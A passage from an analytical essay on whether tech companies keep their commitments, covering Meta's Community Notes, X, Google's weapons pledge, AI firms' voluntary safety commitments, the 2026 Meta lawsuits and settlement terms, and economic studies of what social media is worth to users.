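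A 2025 study of X by Isaac Slaughter and colleagues found that reposts of a misleading post dropped by almost half once it had a community note. But few notes appear. In September 2025 Meta said volunteers had written 15,000 notes and it had published about 6% of them, or roughly 900, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America*. The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match* cites a study that found an average delay of 26 hours on X, by which time most people who will see a post have seen it. Meta used to push posts that fact-checkers rated false down the feed, but it doesn't do this to posts for having a note.

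Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* reports a more direct comparison by the publication Indicator. It found that only 3% of the Instagram posts that the news agency AFP's American bureau had debunked since April 2025 also had a Community Note. AFP has an interest in the survival of Meta's fact-checking programme, which it takes part in elsewhere, but that doesn't affect Indicator's count.

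In March 2026 the Oversight Board advised Meta to keep Community Notes out of repressive countries until it could protect contributors, and out of countries in crisis or with a history of organized disinformation (*Board Provides Country-Level Factors to Guide Community Notes Rollout*). Six months later Meta began testing the notes in 16 Latin American countries, including Nicaragua and Venezuela. Users can't see the notes during the test, and fact-checking continues there for now, so Meta has not yet gone fully against the advice. It has said it will move away from fact-checkers once it is confident the notes work.

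Meta promised that its 2025 changes would bring "more speech and fewer mistakes". In October 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) said Meta still had work to do on this promise too. Before the American midterms, Instagram had wrongly removed an account belonging to the "No Kings" protest movement, and Meta had enforced its fraud rules against the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, during his election campaign.

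### X cuts its staff and leaves a code

Elon Musk kept his most specific promise about content moderation for about three weeks. On 28 October 2022, the day after he bought Twitter, he said the company would form a council with widely diverse viewpoints and would not make major content decisions or reinstate accounts until the council met. In November, before any council had met, he held a poll and reinstated Donald Trump's account. Musk said activist groups had broken a deal not to drive away advertisers, which they denied.

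He told the BBC in April 2023 that he had cut the company's staff from just under 8,000 to about 1,500. According to figures the Australian regulator eSafety later obtained, the number of engineers working on safety had fallen from 279 to 55, while the much larger group of contract moderators had shrunk by only 12%.

Daniel Hickey and colleagues measured hate speech in English on X until June 2023 (*X under Musk's leadership*, 2025). The weekly rate was about 50% higher after Musk bought the platform than in the months before. The study doesn't show how much of the rise was due to staff cuts, since Musk also let banned users return, and some people may have posted abuse to celebrate his arrival.

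In May 2023 Twitter left the EU's code of practice on disinformation, which it had joined under its previous owners. The code was voluntary, so the company could leave without penalty, but it remained bound by the Digital Services Act, whose duties for the largest platforms began that August. Meta still reports under the code. In its report for late 2025, Meta says it continues "to evaluate the applicability of these practices" in light of its January 2025 announcement (Meta 2026).

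### Google's council and its weapons pledge

Google announced an eight-member outside council on AI ethics on 26 March 2019 and dissolved it on 4 April. More than 2,000 employees had signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the head of a conservative think tank, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member had resigned. The council was due to meet four times that year but never met. Its role was only advisory, so dissolving it left Google's managers with the same powers as before.

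Google's pledge on weapons was a more serious commitment, and for a while the company kept it even though doing so cost it business. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. That October it dropped out of bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its new principles.

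Google removed the pledge on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that democracies should lead in AI amid growing global competition, and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together on national security. Whatever the merits of that argument, Google had faced the same question in 2018 and reached the opposite conclusion. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among the other companies that once banned military uses and later sought defence work.

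### What AI companies promised governments

In July 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments by seven AI companies, and nine more companies signed later. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and report their limitations, but nobody was responsible for checking whether they did.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked some of these promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company pays outsiders to report flaws in its AI systems. Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They disagreed on about a quarter of the scores (117 of 480), often because the commitments were vague,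 and settled those with the rest of the team.

The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 4. The weakest area was the security of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Eleven companies scored zero in this area, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, which doesn't fit its own scores.) The second-weakest area was rewards for outsiders who report flaws, at 34%.

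A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept a commitment, which doesn't prove the company broke it. The companies had promised to publish their work for only one of the eight commitments, and describing security measures in detail can help thieves. Other scores were generous, such as the full marks for watermarking given to companies that made no images or audio. The study also can't show that the pledge changed anything, since a company may score well for what it would have done anyway.

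At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers made a more precise promise. Each would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, saying which risks it considered intolerable. If it couldn't keep a model's risks below that level, it would not develop or deploy the model. Four more companies joined later. By March 2025, 12 companies had published a framework, according to METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. xAI had published only a draft. It promised a revised version within three months but took six. Mistral and Z.ai, which had also signed, still had no full framework when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence in June 2026.

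The Institute's index is the broadest regular comparison of developers' safety practices. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and a survey. The Institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator, so the grades are informed opinions rather than measurements. The results still resemble those of Wang and colleagues, who used a different method:

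| Company | White House commitments met, end of 2024 | Safety index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | not graded |
| Meta | 67% | D+ |
| Apple | 13% | not graded |
| xAI | did not sign | F |

The Future of Life Institute's highest overall grade for any company was a C+. It gave none better than a D+ for plans to keep control of far more capable systems.

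### Safety policies with a way out

Most importantly, the index's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, all of which had made the Seoul commitment, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous.

Anthropic promised in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safeguards. It dropped that unilateral promise in version 3.0, in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that such commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". OpenAI revised its policy in April 2025 so that it may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones, though it says it would first announce the change and check that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Its leaders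 can also override its internal safety advisers.

Companies should sometimes change their policies as they learn more. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that the COVID-19 virus was man-made, and that May it stopped, because scientists and governments were taking the possibility of a laboratory leak more seriously. An AI developer will also learn that some of its tests measure the wrong thing, or that a safeguard blocks students but doesn't stop criminals.

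The companies justify the changes to their pause pledges mainly by pointing to what competitors are doing, rather than to evidence that the models are safer than expected. The argument has some force, because if the most careful developer stops alone, less careful ones will set the pace. But Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and a promise to stop matters most when stopping would put a company behind. Also, if each developer may relax its safeguards once a rival has, a single reckless company can release all the others from their promises.

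Anthropic has kept a less drastic promise. Its policy required stricter safeguards for any model that could substantially help people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons. In May 2025 it applied them to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model had this ability. The safeguards included filters that use extra computing power and sometimes block harmless questions. They made the product somewhat worse and more expensive, but Anthropic could still sell it.

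### Which promises last

Whether the companies kept a promise has depended largely on how much it cost them. Meta has for years obeyed the Oversight Board's decisions on individual posts, which costs it almost nothing. All 16 companies in the White House study had reported their models' capabilities, which also helps to sell the models, but only Anthropic showed that it had a programme to catch insiders who might steal a model. The main exception is Google's refusal of Pentagon work, which it gave up when it wanted the business.

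A promise is also easier to enforce if outsiders can tell whether the company has kept it. Anyone can see whether Meta has restored a post, or whether a developer has published a framework by February. But a specific number doesn't help outsiders if only the company can check it. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. The following May, just after OpenAI disbanded the team, Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to that amount.

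Someone also has to be able to impose serious consequences on a company that breaks its promises. Google's employees did this in 2018, when the company feared losing scarce AI researchers. They had less power by April 2024, when Google fired about 50 workers after protests against a cloud contract with Israel. Courts can issue orders that a company can't revoke, and some AI developers have corporate structures meant to restrain their own managers. A law may help even before it takes effect. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, although some still had no numerical thresholds or independent audits.

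## Have courts and regulators changed what the companies do?

Meta can't withdraw from a court order by announcement, as it did from its American fact-checking programme. Before 2026, American courts issued few orders about the design of social media because they usually dismissed such lawsuits under Section 230 before a jury heard them. The Rohingya refugees lost their appeal on that ground. But in 2026 a young Californian, New Mexico and a coalition of other states got past Section 230 by suing over something other than users' posts.

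### Suing over the design and the sales talk

Since Section 230 protects companies only as publishers of other people's posts, one way around it is to sue over the design of the product. If a 13-year-old sleeps badly because Instagram's feed never ends, videos start by themselves and notifications arrive at one in the morning, her lawyers can argue that Meta could fix all three features without removing, or even reading, anyone's posts. The companies answer that an endless feed with no posts in it would keep nobody awake, so the posts must cause part of the harm.

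Judges have differed on which claims can proceed. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the judge in Epic's case against Apple, also oversees the federal lawsuits over teenagers. In 2023 she ruled that families couldn't base product claims on missing default time limits or night-time blocks, because adding those would mean publishing less of other people's material. She let them sue over weak parental controls and age checks. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that Section 230 did not bar that state's design claims against Meta, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). The Ninth Circuit ruled against the Rohingya refugees 18 days later.

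Plaintiffs can also sue over a company's own statements. If Meta tells parents that Instagram is safe while its research gives it reason for doubt, Section 230 doesn't cover the misleading statement, because Meta made it. These claims depend on proving what the company knew, so leaked documents are important evidence. Such lawsuits suit state governments, because consumer protection laws often set a penalty for each violation and don't require the state to show that a particular child was harmed.

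### One woman in Los Angeles

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old known in court as K.G.M., had started on YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She said the apps' design had hooked her and worsened her depression and anxiety. Snap and TikTok settled with her before the trial. Because of Section 230, the judge told jurors not to hold the companies responsible for the content K.G.M. had seen.

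Meta's lawyers blamed the plaintiff's troubled home life and pointed out that none of her therapists had named social media as the cause. Google said YouTube was a streaming service, not social media. The jury assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta, and both companies said they would appeal.

In California, a plaintiff must show that the defendant's negligence was a substantial factor in the harm, but not that it was the main cause. The verdict is therefore compatible with research that finds a small average effect on teenagers. The verdict also matters more for later cases than for Meta's finances. If 500 other plaintiffs won the same amount, the companies would owe $3 billion, though juries may well decide weaker cases differently.

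### Two awards in New Mexico

A day earlier, a jury in Santa Fe had decided New Mexico's child-safety case. Investigators for the state had opened accounts in the names of invented children, received sexual material and messages from adults, and sued Meta in December 2023. The jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and imposed the maximum penalty for each:

75,000 × $5,000 = $375 million

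In a second phase, held without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled on 6 August that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms the health or safety of a whole community. He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, including $420 million for treatment, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* (2026).

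Press reports give several totals for this case. The jury's penalty was $375 million and the judge's order was for $567 million, which together make $942 million. Bracy rounds this to $1 billion in *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion dollar settlement*. None of these figures includes the $25 billion privacy penalty from a separate New Mexico lawsuit.

Biedscheid also ordered age checks and limits on contact between adults and minors, and he capped a minor's combined use of the two apps at 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day. The Cibola Citizen's *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Pay $942 Million, Overhaul Youth Protections* reports that he did not directly regulate Meta's algorithms. The order applies only in New Mexico and sets no deadline for the new features, according to PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*. Meta has said it will appeal.

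### What Meta agreed with the other states

The largest case came to trial in Oakland on 18 August 2026, with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey going first. The states accused Meta of designing features to addict children, misleading the public about the risks and collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent. Gonzalez Rogers had refused in June to dismiss the claims, finding that a jury needed to decide the disputed facts, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*. The two sides settled after about a week of testimony.

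Gonzalez Rogers signed the consent judgment on 26 August, so the court has approved the agreement. It covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Meta denies the allegations and admits no liability. Its main duties towards users under 18, as PPC Land sets them out from the filed text, are these:

- **Time.** Facebook and Instagram together stop after two hours a day unless a supervising parent allows more.
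- **Night.** Both apps stop from midnight to 6 a.m., and Meta turns off most notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours.
- **Feed.** Teenagers can choose a chronological feed of accounts they follow and can switch off autoplay. Parents can make either setting compulsory.
- **Comparison.** Meta hides the number of likes by default and removes filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.
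- **Reports.** When a teenager reports harmful content in English or Spanish, Meta should normally decide within six hours.

The two-hour time limit, which the Associated Press called "hard", doesn't count messages or videos of at least 22 minutes. A child who reaches the limit can still watch a 25-minute video on Instagram, or open TikTok.

All of this depends on Meta knowing which users are teenagers. Within a year it must apply age checks to every user in the participating states, and the agreement limits how often those checks can be wrong. If Meta uses another company's method, for example, the method may mistake no more than 3% of users aged 13 to 15 for adults, and no more than 10% of those aged 16 and 17. The limits are looser at first for Meta's own methods. If Meta hasn't established a new user's age within 14 days, it must treat that user as a teenager.

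An independent auditor, paid by Meta, will have access to internal documents and raw data and will publish summaries of its findings. This is a large improvement on Meta assessing itself. But the audit does not cover the ban on deceptive statements about safety, and the states can enforce that ban only if a majority of a six-office committee agrees.

*Time limits and a midnight cutoff* (Ortutay and Grantham-Philips, 2026) quotes Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified for the states, as saying that the agreement "allows Meta to define harm". He has a point, because the agreement identifies inappropriate content largely by Meta's own Community Standards, some of which Meta unilaterally loosened in January 2025.

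Most duties last ten years, but the time limit and night block last only about five unless Snap, TikTok and YouTube all accept similar rules. If they do, the limits last the full ten years and tighten to one hour per app and no use from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

### Why the totals differ

Some of the money also depends on Meta's rivals. The court documents divide it as follows:

| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
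| Guaranteed, in ten instalments | $11.66 billion |
| Conditional on rivals, in ten instalments | $5.02 billion |
| Cambridge Analytica claims | $0.46 billion |
| States' legal and investigation costs | $0.08 billion |
| Total | about $17.2 billion |

The states announced $17.1 billion. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) gives a figure of about $18 billion, apparently because it includes Texas's separate deal for more than $1 billion.

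The states receive the conditional part only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all adopt the limits, with the most profitable of them also committing to matching payments. If that never happens, Meta keeps the $5.02 billion. Meta therefore gains financially if its competitors refuse, although it has publicly urged TikTok and YouTube to join. It may sincerely want them to, since teenagers who reach Meta's limit can otherwise switch to their apps.

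Very little has reached users yet. Meta had until 26 September 2026 to make the first payment. It has until late December to introduce the reminders to take a break and the option of a chronological feed. The time limit and night block are due by late February 2027, and the age-check targets apply from August 2027. The two sides were supposed to choose the auditor by 26 October, but neither appears to have announced one by early December.

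However, the lawsuits may have changed Instagram before any judgment. In September 2024, eleven months after the states sued, Meta launched Teen Accounts, which make teenagers' profiles private by default. Meta may have been planning something similar anyway, but the prospect of a trial gave it a strong reason to show that it was acting.

### Is $17.1 billion enough to deter?

The reasoning is the same as for broken promises. A penalty deters a company that cares only about money if:

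chance of the penalty × size of the penalty > gain from the conduct

Set against Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion, the agreement with the states is small:

$17.1 billion ÷ 10 years = $1.71 billion a year

$1.71 billion ÷ $201 billion = 0.85%

If the rivals never follow and Meta pays only the guaranteed $12.1 billion, the share falls to 0.6%. Spreading the payments over time also lowers their cost. At 8% interest, ten equal yearly payments totaling $17.1 billion, starting today, have a present value of about $12.4 billion.

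Revenue gives a sense of scale, but the condition for deterrence concerns what Meta gained from the conduct, which is much harder to estimate. Amanda Raffoul and colleagues calculated in 2023, from public data, that Instagram had earned about $4.8 billion from advertising to American users under 18 in the previous year. Suppose the disputed features had raised that income by a fifth. Without them Instagram would have made $4 billion, so the gain was $0.8 billion a year, or $5.6 billion over the seven years from 2019. Then:

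$5.6 billion ÷ $12.1 billion = 46%

On these assumptions, the guaranteed payments would have deterred Meta in 2019 only if its managers had put the chance of having to make them above about 46%. Given how reliably Section 230 had protected the company until then, they probably thought it was much lower. The true gain could be several times larger or smaller, and a teenager who forms the habit may bring in money for decades.

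Managers making the same decision in 2026 would see a higher chance of paying. The agreement doesn't release claims by individuals, schools and school districts, so more verdicts like the one in Los Angeles are possible. A very large penalty can also influence a company even if it is unlikely. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports that Meta told the court penalties in the Oakland case might reach $1.4 trillion. Legal experts thought that close to impossible, but even a 1% chance would mean an expected cost of $14 billion.

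Investors have seemed calm about the smaller sums. Fortune (2026) reported that New Mexico's $942 million was about 1.6% of Meta's 2025 profit, and that the company's shares fell by less than half a percent after the August order.

### Europe's regulator

Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Commission can demand data from large platforms, order changes and impose fines without an injured plaintiff or a jury. On 5 December 2025 it issued its first fine under the act, €120 million against X, for three transparency failures. X sold blue check marks that looked like proof of identity, kept an inadequate public library of its advertisements and obstructed researchers who wanted public data. The fine did not cover illegal posts or disinformation, which the Commission was still investigating two years after opening its case.

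X challenged the fine in the EU's General Court. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, called the fine an attack on American technology companies. Later that month his department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the act, from entering the United States. Europe can therefore regulate American companies, but doing so may bring it into conflict with the US government.

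The Commission's cases about children resemble the American ones. In February 2026 it issued preliminary findings that TikTok's design was addictive, and in April that Meta had failed to keep children under 13 off Facebook and Instagram. In July it objected to those two apps' infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalized recommendations. A preliminary finding is a formal accusation that the company can answer before the Commission decides. The act's maximum fine is 6% of annual revenue, which would be about $12.1 billion for Meta based on its 2025 revenue. Meta has guaranteed the American states almost exactly the same amount, but has ten years to pay it.

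American plaintiffs have so far obtained more money from Meta over children than European regulators have, and PPC Land points out that their agreement already addresses three of the four features the Commission criticized in July. But the agreement doesn't protect children in Europe. The European law also applies to every platform above a certain size, so the Commission can impose similar duties on TikTok, YouTube and Meta without waiting for them to agree.

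### How long the remedies took

How long a remedy took depends on which warning one counts as the first. These dates are reasonable choices, but others are possible:

| Problem | Early warning | First binding remedy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica's data | December 2015, The Guardian's report | July 2019, FTC settlement | 3 years 7 months |
| Instagram and girls' body image | 2019, Meta's internal slide | August 2026, consent judgment | about 7 years |
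| X's paid check marks | November 2022, a wave of impostors | December 2025, Commission decision | about 3 years |
| TikTok Lite's rewards | April 2024, Commission's inquiry | August 2024, binding commitments | less than 4 months |
| Hate speech in Myanmar | 2013, activists' warnings | none by a court | – |

In May 2021, without having seen the slide about body image, 44 attorneys general urged Facebook to abandon its plan for a children's version of Instagram (Minnesota Attorney General, 2026). They sued in October 2023 and won enforceable limits in August 2026. Some delay was to be expected, but a girl who was 13 in 2019 was 20 by then and too old for any of the new protections.

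The TikTok Lite case shows that regulators can act quickly. TikTok had just launched the app in France and Spain, where users earned points for watching videos and could exchange the points for vouchers. The Commission threatened to suspend the rewards, TikTok paused them within two days, and that August it made a binding promise not to bring them back in the EU. TikTok had little to lose, since hardly anyone had come to rely on the programme. Infinite scroll is much harder to remove because it was already a normal part of several very profitable apps when regulators objected to it.

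### Speech, privacy and smaller rivals

A midnight block stops teenagers from reading the news as well as watching make-up videos. American children have free-speech rights, and in 2011 the Supreme Court relied on those rights when it struck down a Californian ban on selling them violent video games. AEI's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* describes a related objection, that some of the changes would have been unconstitutional if a legislature had imposed them. Meta could consent to the limits for itself, but nobody asked teenagers for their consent. The law is still changing, and in August 2026 a federal judge ruled that algorithmic feeds for minors are not protected speech. The agreement also leaves messaging open at night and lets parents relax the daily limit, so it restricts speech less than Australia's ban on accounts does.

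Age checks reduce adults' privacy too. Meta can't tell which users are 15 without assessing everyone else, and users whose age remains uncertain may have to show their face or an identity document. Such records can leak. In October 2025 Discord, a chat service, said that hackers might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents from a contractor. Meta must delete data collected only for age checks once it no longer needs them, though it may keep data on children under 13 to train the software that detects them. Because the error limits apply to teenagers mistaken for adults, Meta also has a reason to treat adults whose age is uncertain as teenagers.

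Age checks cost small companies a larger share of their revenue. If a system costs $20 million a year to run, Meta would spend 0.01% of its revenue on it, while a rival with revenue of $100 million would spend 20%. ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age assurance architecture* adds that the states gave Meta legal protection for its system, and that other companies can't assume they will get the same.

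AEI reports that some critics call the outcome "regulatory capture via litigation", and parts of the agreement support that view. If a participating state later gives Snap, TikTok or YouTube easier terms on age checks, time limits or auditing, it must ease Meta's terms too. The agreement makes some allowance for smaller companies. Only companies with annual profits above $10 billion have to match Meta's payments, and a new app counts only once it has at least five million American teenagers a month who use it for an average of half an hour a day. But if a new app of that size refused the limits, Meta's stricter limits would not apply, even if Snap, TikTok and YouTube had all accepted them.

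## How can the record be weighed fairly against the benefits?

Jurors in Santa Fe and Los Angeles had to decide what Meta had done wrong. They were not asked whether people are better off with Instagram than without it, and verdicts cannot settle that. Anyone arguing against private control needs to answer that question, because another arrangement might prevent some of the harm but also lose some of the benefits. Economists have tried to put a price on those benefits, with odd results.

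### What would you take to give it up?

If a shopper would pay $100 for a pair of shoes and gets them for $70, economists say she gains $30 of consumer surplus. Facebook charges its users nothing, so its whole value to them is consumer surplus, and hardly any of that appears in national income statistics. *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers, 2019) measured this surplus by offering people money to give up Facebook.

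The researchers asked each person in a representative sample of American Facebook users to choose between keeping Facebook and giving it up for a month in return for a set sum, which varied between people from $1 to $1,000. They carried out the choices of one respondent in 200, and paid those who gave up Facebook only after checking that they had stayed off it. Half of the users would have given up Facebook for a month for about $48 in 2016 and about $38 in 2017, though the samples were too small to show whether the drop was real.

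A larger survey asked Americans how much money they would want in exchange for giving up whole categories of service for a year, though no real payments were made. The median answers in 2017 were $17,530 for search engines, $8,414 for email, $3,648 for maps and $322 for social media. Many people need search engines for work, and someone who lost access to all of them would have no close substitute.

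These sums are rough. At $38 a month, a year of Facebook comes to about $450, which is more than people wanted for giving up all social media, including Facebook. One reason may be that the first survey covered only Facebook users and the second covered internet users in general. The wording of the question matters even more. *Social media, wasting time, and product traps* (Sunstein, 2026) reports a survey in which the median Facebook user would pay $5 a month to use the site but wanted $99 a month to stop. People often ask about twice as much to give something up as they would pay to get it, so a ratio of about twenty is far above the usual. Sunstein suspects that some of the low answers were protests against paying for something that had always been free, and that some users regard their time on Facebook as wasted.

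Another of his puzzles comes from the 2018 deactivation study. After a month off Facebook, people felt better but still wanted about $86 to stay off for another month, compared with $100 before the first. Perhaps they missed things that a well-being questionnaire doesn't measure, such as news of their relatives.

The order of the services is more reliable than the amounts. Brynjolfsson later worked with Meta, which had no veto over the results, on a study of nearly 40,000 Facebook users in 13 countries. *How Much Is Your Favorite Free App Worth to You?* (Savchuk, 2024) reports that these users also valued Google Search most and put Facebook somewhere in the middle. The study valued ten free services at more than $2.5 trillion a year, and poorer people gained more relative to their incomes. If that estimate is even roughly right, the benefits are far larger than any penalty in the record.

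### Paying for everyone to leave

All these studies measure how much money a person would want for leaving while everyone else stays. That is the right measure if other people's use doesn't hurt her once she has left. On a campus where parties, gossip and jokes all pass through one app, other people's use may hurt her a good deal.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Product market traps in social media* with more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked how much each student would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while the others kept using it. Then they asked the same question, assuming that the other participants at the student's university would also be offered money to leave. Finally, they asked students to value a deactivation that covered all the participants at their university, including themselves. Students could say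 either that they would need to be paid for this or that they would pay to make it happen.

The average values for four weeks were as follows. A minus sign means that students would pay to be rid of the app:

| What the students valued | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the app while others stay (users) | $55 | $47 |
| Keeping the app while others are also paid to leave (users) | $39 | $37 |
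| The app's existence on campus (users) | −$24 | −$6 |
| The app's existence on campus (users and non-users) | −$43 | −$9 |

To see how the first and third rows fit together, take an average TikTok user and count a campus without TikTok as zero:

everyone uses it, including her: −$24

everyone uses it except her: −$24 − $55 = −$79

She keeps scrolling because losing $24 is better than losing $79. An economist using the first method on 1,000 students like her would report that TikTok gives them $55,000 of value a month, while the last question shows a loss of $24,000. The gap is $79 per student, which is what each would lose by being the only one without the app. Among students who still used an app they wished didn't exist, 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok said the main reason was fear of missing out.

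Only 5% of the students wanted a world without map apps, so they weren't simply tired of their phones. Some may also have doubted that a mass deactivation would happen. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, an earlier paper by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), reports that the deactivation depended on recruiting two thirds of the students at a university, and that participants put the chance of the Instagram deactivation at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely valued the app's existence even less.

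A month is also short enough that a student might enjoy a break in which nobody posts without wanting the app gone for good. The survey gives some reason to suspect this of TikTok users. About 60% put a negative value on the app's existence for the month, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram the figures were 46% and 57%, so this objection explains less of the result there. The study covered no children or middle-aged people, but it does lend support to Jonathan Haidt's argument for quitting together.

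The ordinary method already gives large estimates of AI's benefits. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) found that American chatbot users wanted an average of $124.50 to give up chatbots for a month, or $172 billion a year across the country. The median was only about $11, so a minority of users accounts for most of the total. By July 2026 the estimate had reached $183 billion, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* The researchers state that they leave out effects on other people, so a student who uses a chatbot only because her classmates do would still be counted as benefiting from it.

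### Benefits that are easy to miss

A median doesn't show benefits that matter a great deal to only a few people, or to most people but only rarely. After the February 2023 earthquakes in Turkey, people trapped under buildings posted their addresses on Twitter, and volunteer programmers gathered the posts into a map for rescuers. The government restricted access to Twitter for about half a day during the search. No one has a good count of the lives the posts saved, but a survey about giving up Twitter for a month would have missed that use almost entirely.

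Survey estimates of what private messaging is worth to users vary widely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that students in a European laboratory wanted €536 to give up WhatsApp for a month, while the median American wanted $155 to give up all instant messaging for a year. Since 2016 WhatsApp has encrypted messages by default so that only the sender and the recipient can read them, which also hides criminals' messages from the company. Spies have more reason to break into a phone when they can't read its messages in transit. In 2019 customers of NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, targeted the phones of about 1,400 WhatsApp users, including journalists and human rights workers. WhatsApp sued, and in 2025 a judge barred NSO from targeting its users.

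There is some direct evidence of benefits to isolated people. In a study published in 2012, Paul Wicks and colleagues surveyed people with epilepsy who used PatientsLikeMe, a website where patients share their experiences. Of 63 who had previously known nobody else with epilepsy to talk to, 40 had found someone through the site. Respondents chose to take part, so the results may overstate how often the site helps. Still, a person with a rare illness in a small town has few other ways to meet a fellow patient.

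As with harms, a benefit of messaging or online friendship counts in favour of Meta's control only to the extent that another controller would not have provided it. PatientsLikeMe was small, and its members didn't need engagement-based ranking to find one another. WhatsApp's encryption came from the developers of Signal, a messaging app that a non-profit foundation now runs. However, Meta brought encryption to more than a billion people, which Signal has never done.

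### Who gets caught

Journalists rarely report the harms that companies prevent, for example when a moderator closes an extortionist's account before he contacts anyone. Readers also prefer bad news. Claire Robertson and colleagues analysed about 105,000 headline variations that the website Upworthy had tested on its readers, and reported in 2023 that each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3%. Newspapers too have a commercial reason to publish what people click on.

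The record also depends on who gets caught:

documented failures = actual failures × chance that outsiders learn of each

If one company makes 100 harmful decisions and outsiders learn of 20% of them, while its rival makes 200 and outsiders learn of 5%, the first will have 20 known scandals and the second will have 10, although the second made twice as many harmful decisions. Meta has faced Frances Haugen's disclosures, several large trials and years of attention from Reuters, so more of its harmful decisions may have become public. It may also have behaved worse than its rivals, and a count of scandals can't show which explanation is right.

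In October 2024 Kentucky's attorney general filed a complaint against TikTok with passages blacked out, but Kentucky Public Radio found that it could read them by copying the text. According to company documents cited in those passages, when TikTok tested a tool meant to help teenagers limit their time on the app, average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. TikTok said the complaint took its documents out of context. If the redaction had worked, TikTok would have looked better on this point for as long as the passages stayed sealed.

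Publicity makes the known failures look more typical than they are, while secrecy hides others. These biases don't cancel out exactly. Better data, which the companies hold, would help correct both.

### Looking through the company's window

CrowdTangle showed which public posts on Facebook and Instagram were getting the most reactions. Meta bought it in 2016 and let journalists and researchers use it for free. A New York Times columnist used it to publish daily lists of Facebook's most popular links, which right-wing commentators often led. Meta correctly objected that the lists measured reactions rather than how many people saw a post, but it didn't regularly publish viewing figures at the time. It closed CrowdTangle in August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. The replacement, the Meta Content Library, holds more kinds of data, but Meta opened it only to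 academic and non-profit researchers, which left out most newsrooms.

Twitter used to give academics free access to large numbers of posts. It ended this access in 2023, under Elon Musk, and one of the paid plans that followed cost $5,000 a month. That November, Reuters reported on a survey in which researchers said they had cancelled, suspended or changed more than 100 studies of the platform.

The EU's Digital Services Act is meant to take decisions about researchers' access to data away from the companies. According to the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, researchers can ask a large platform directly for public data, or ask a national regulator to approve them for data that isn't public. Either way, the research has to concern a risk to European society, such as interference in elections.

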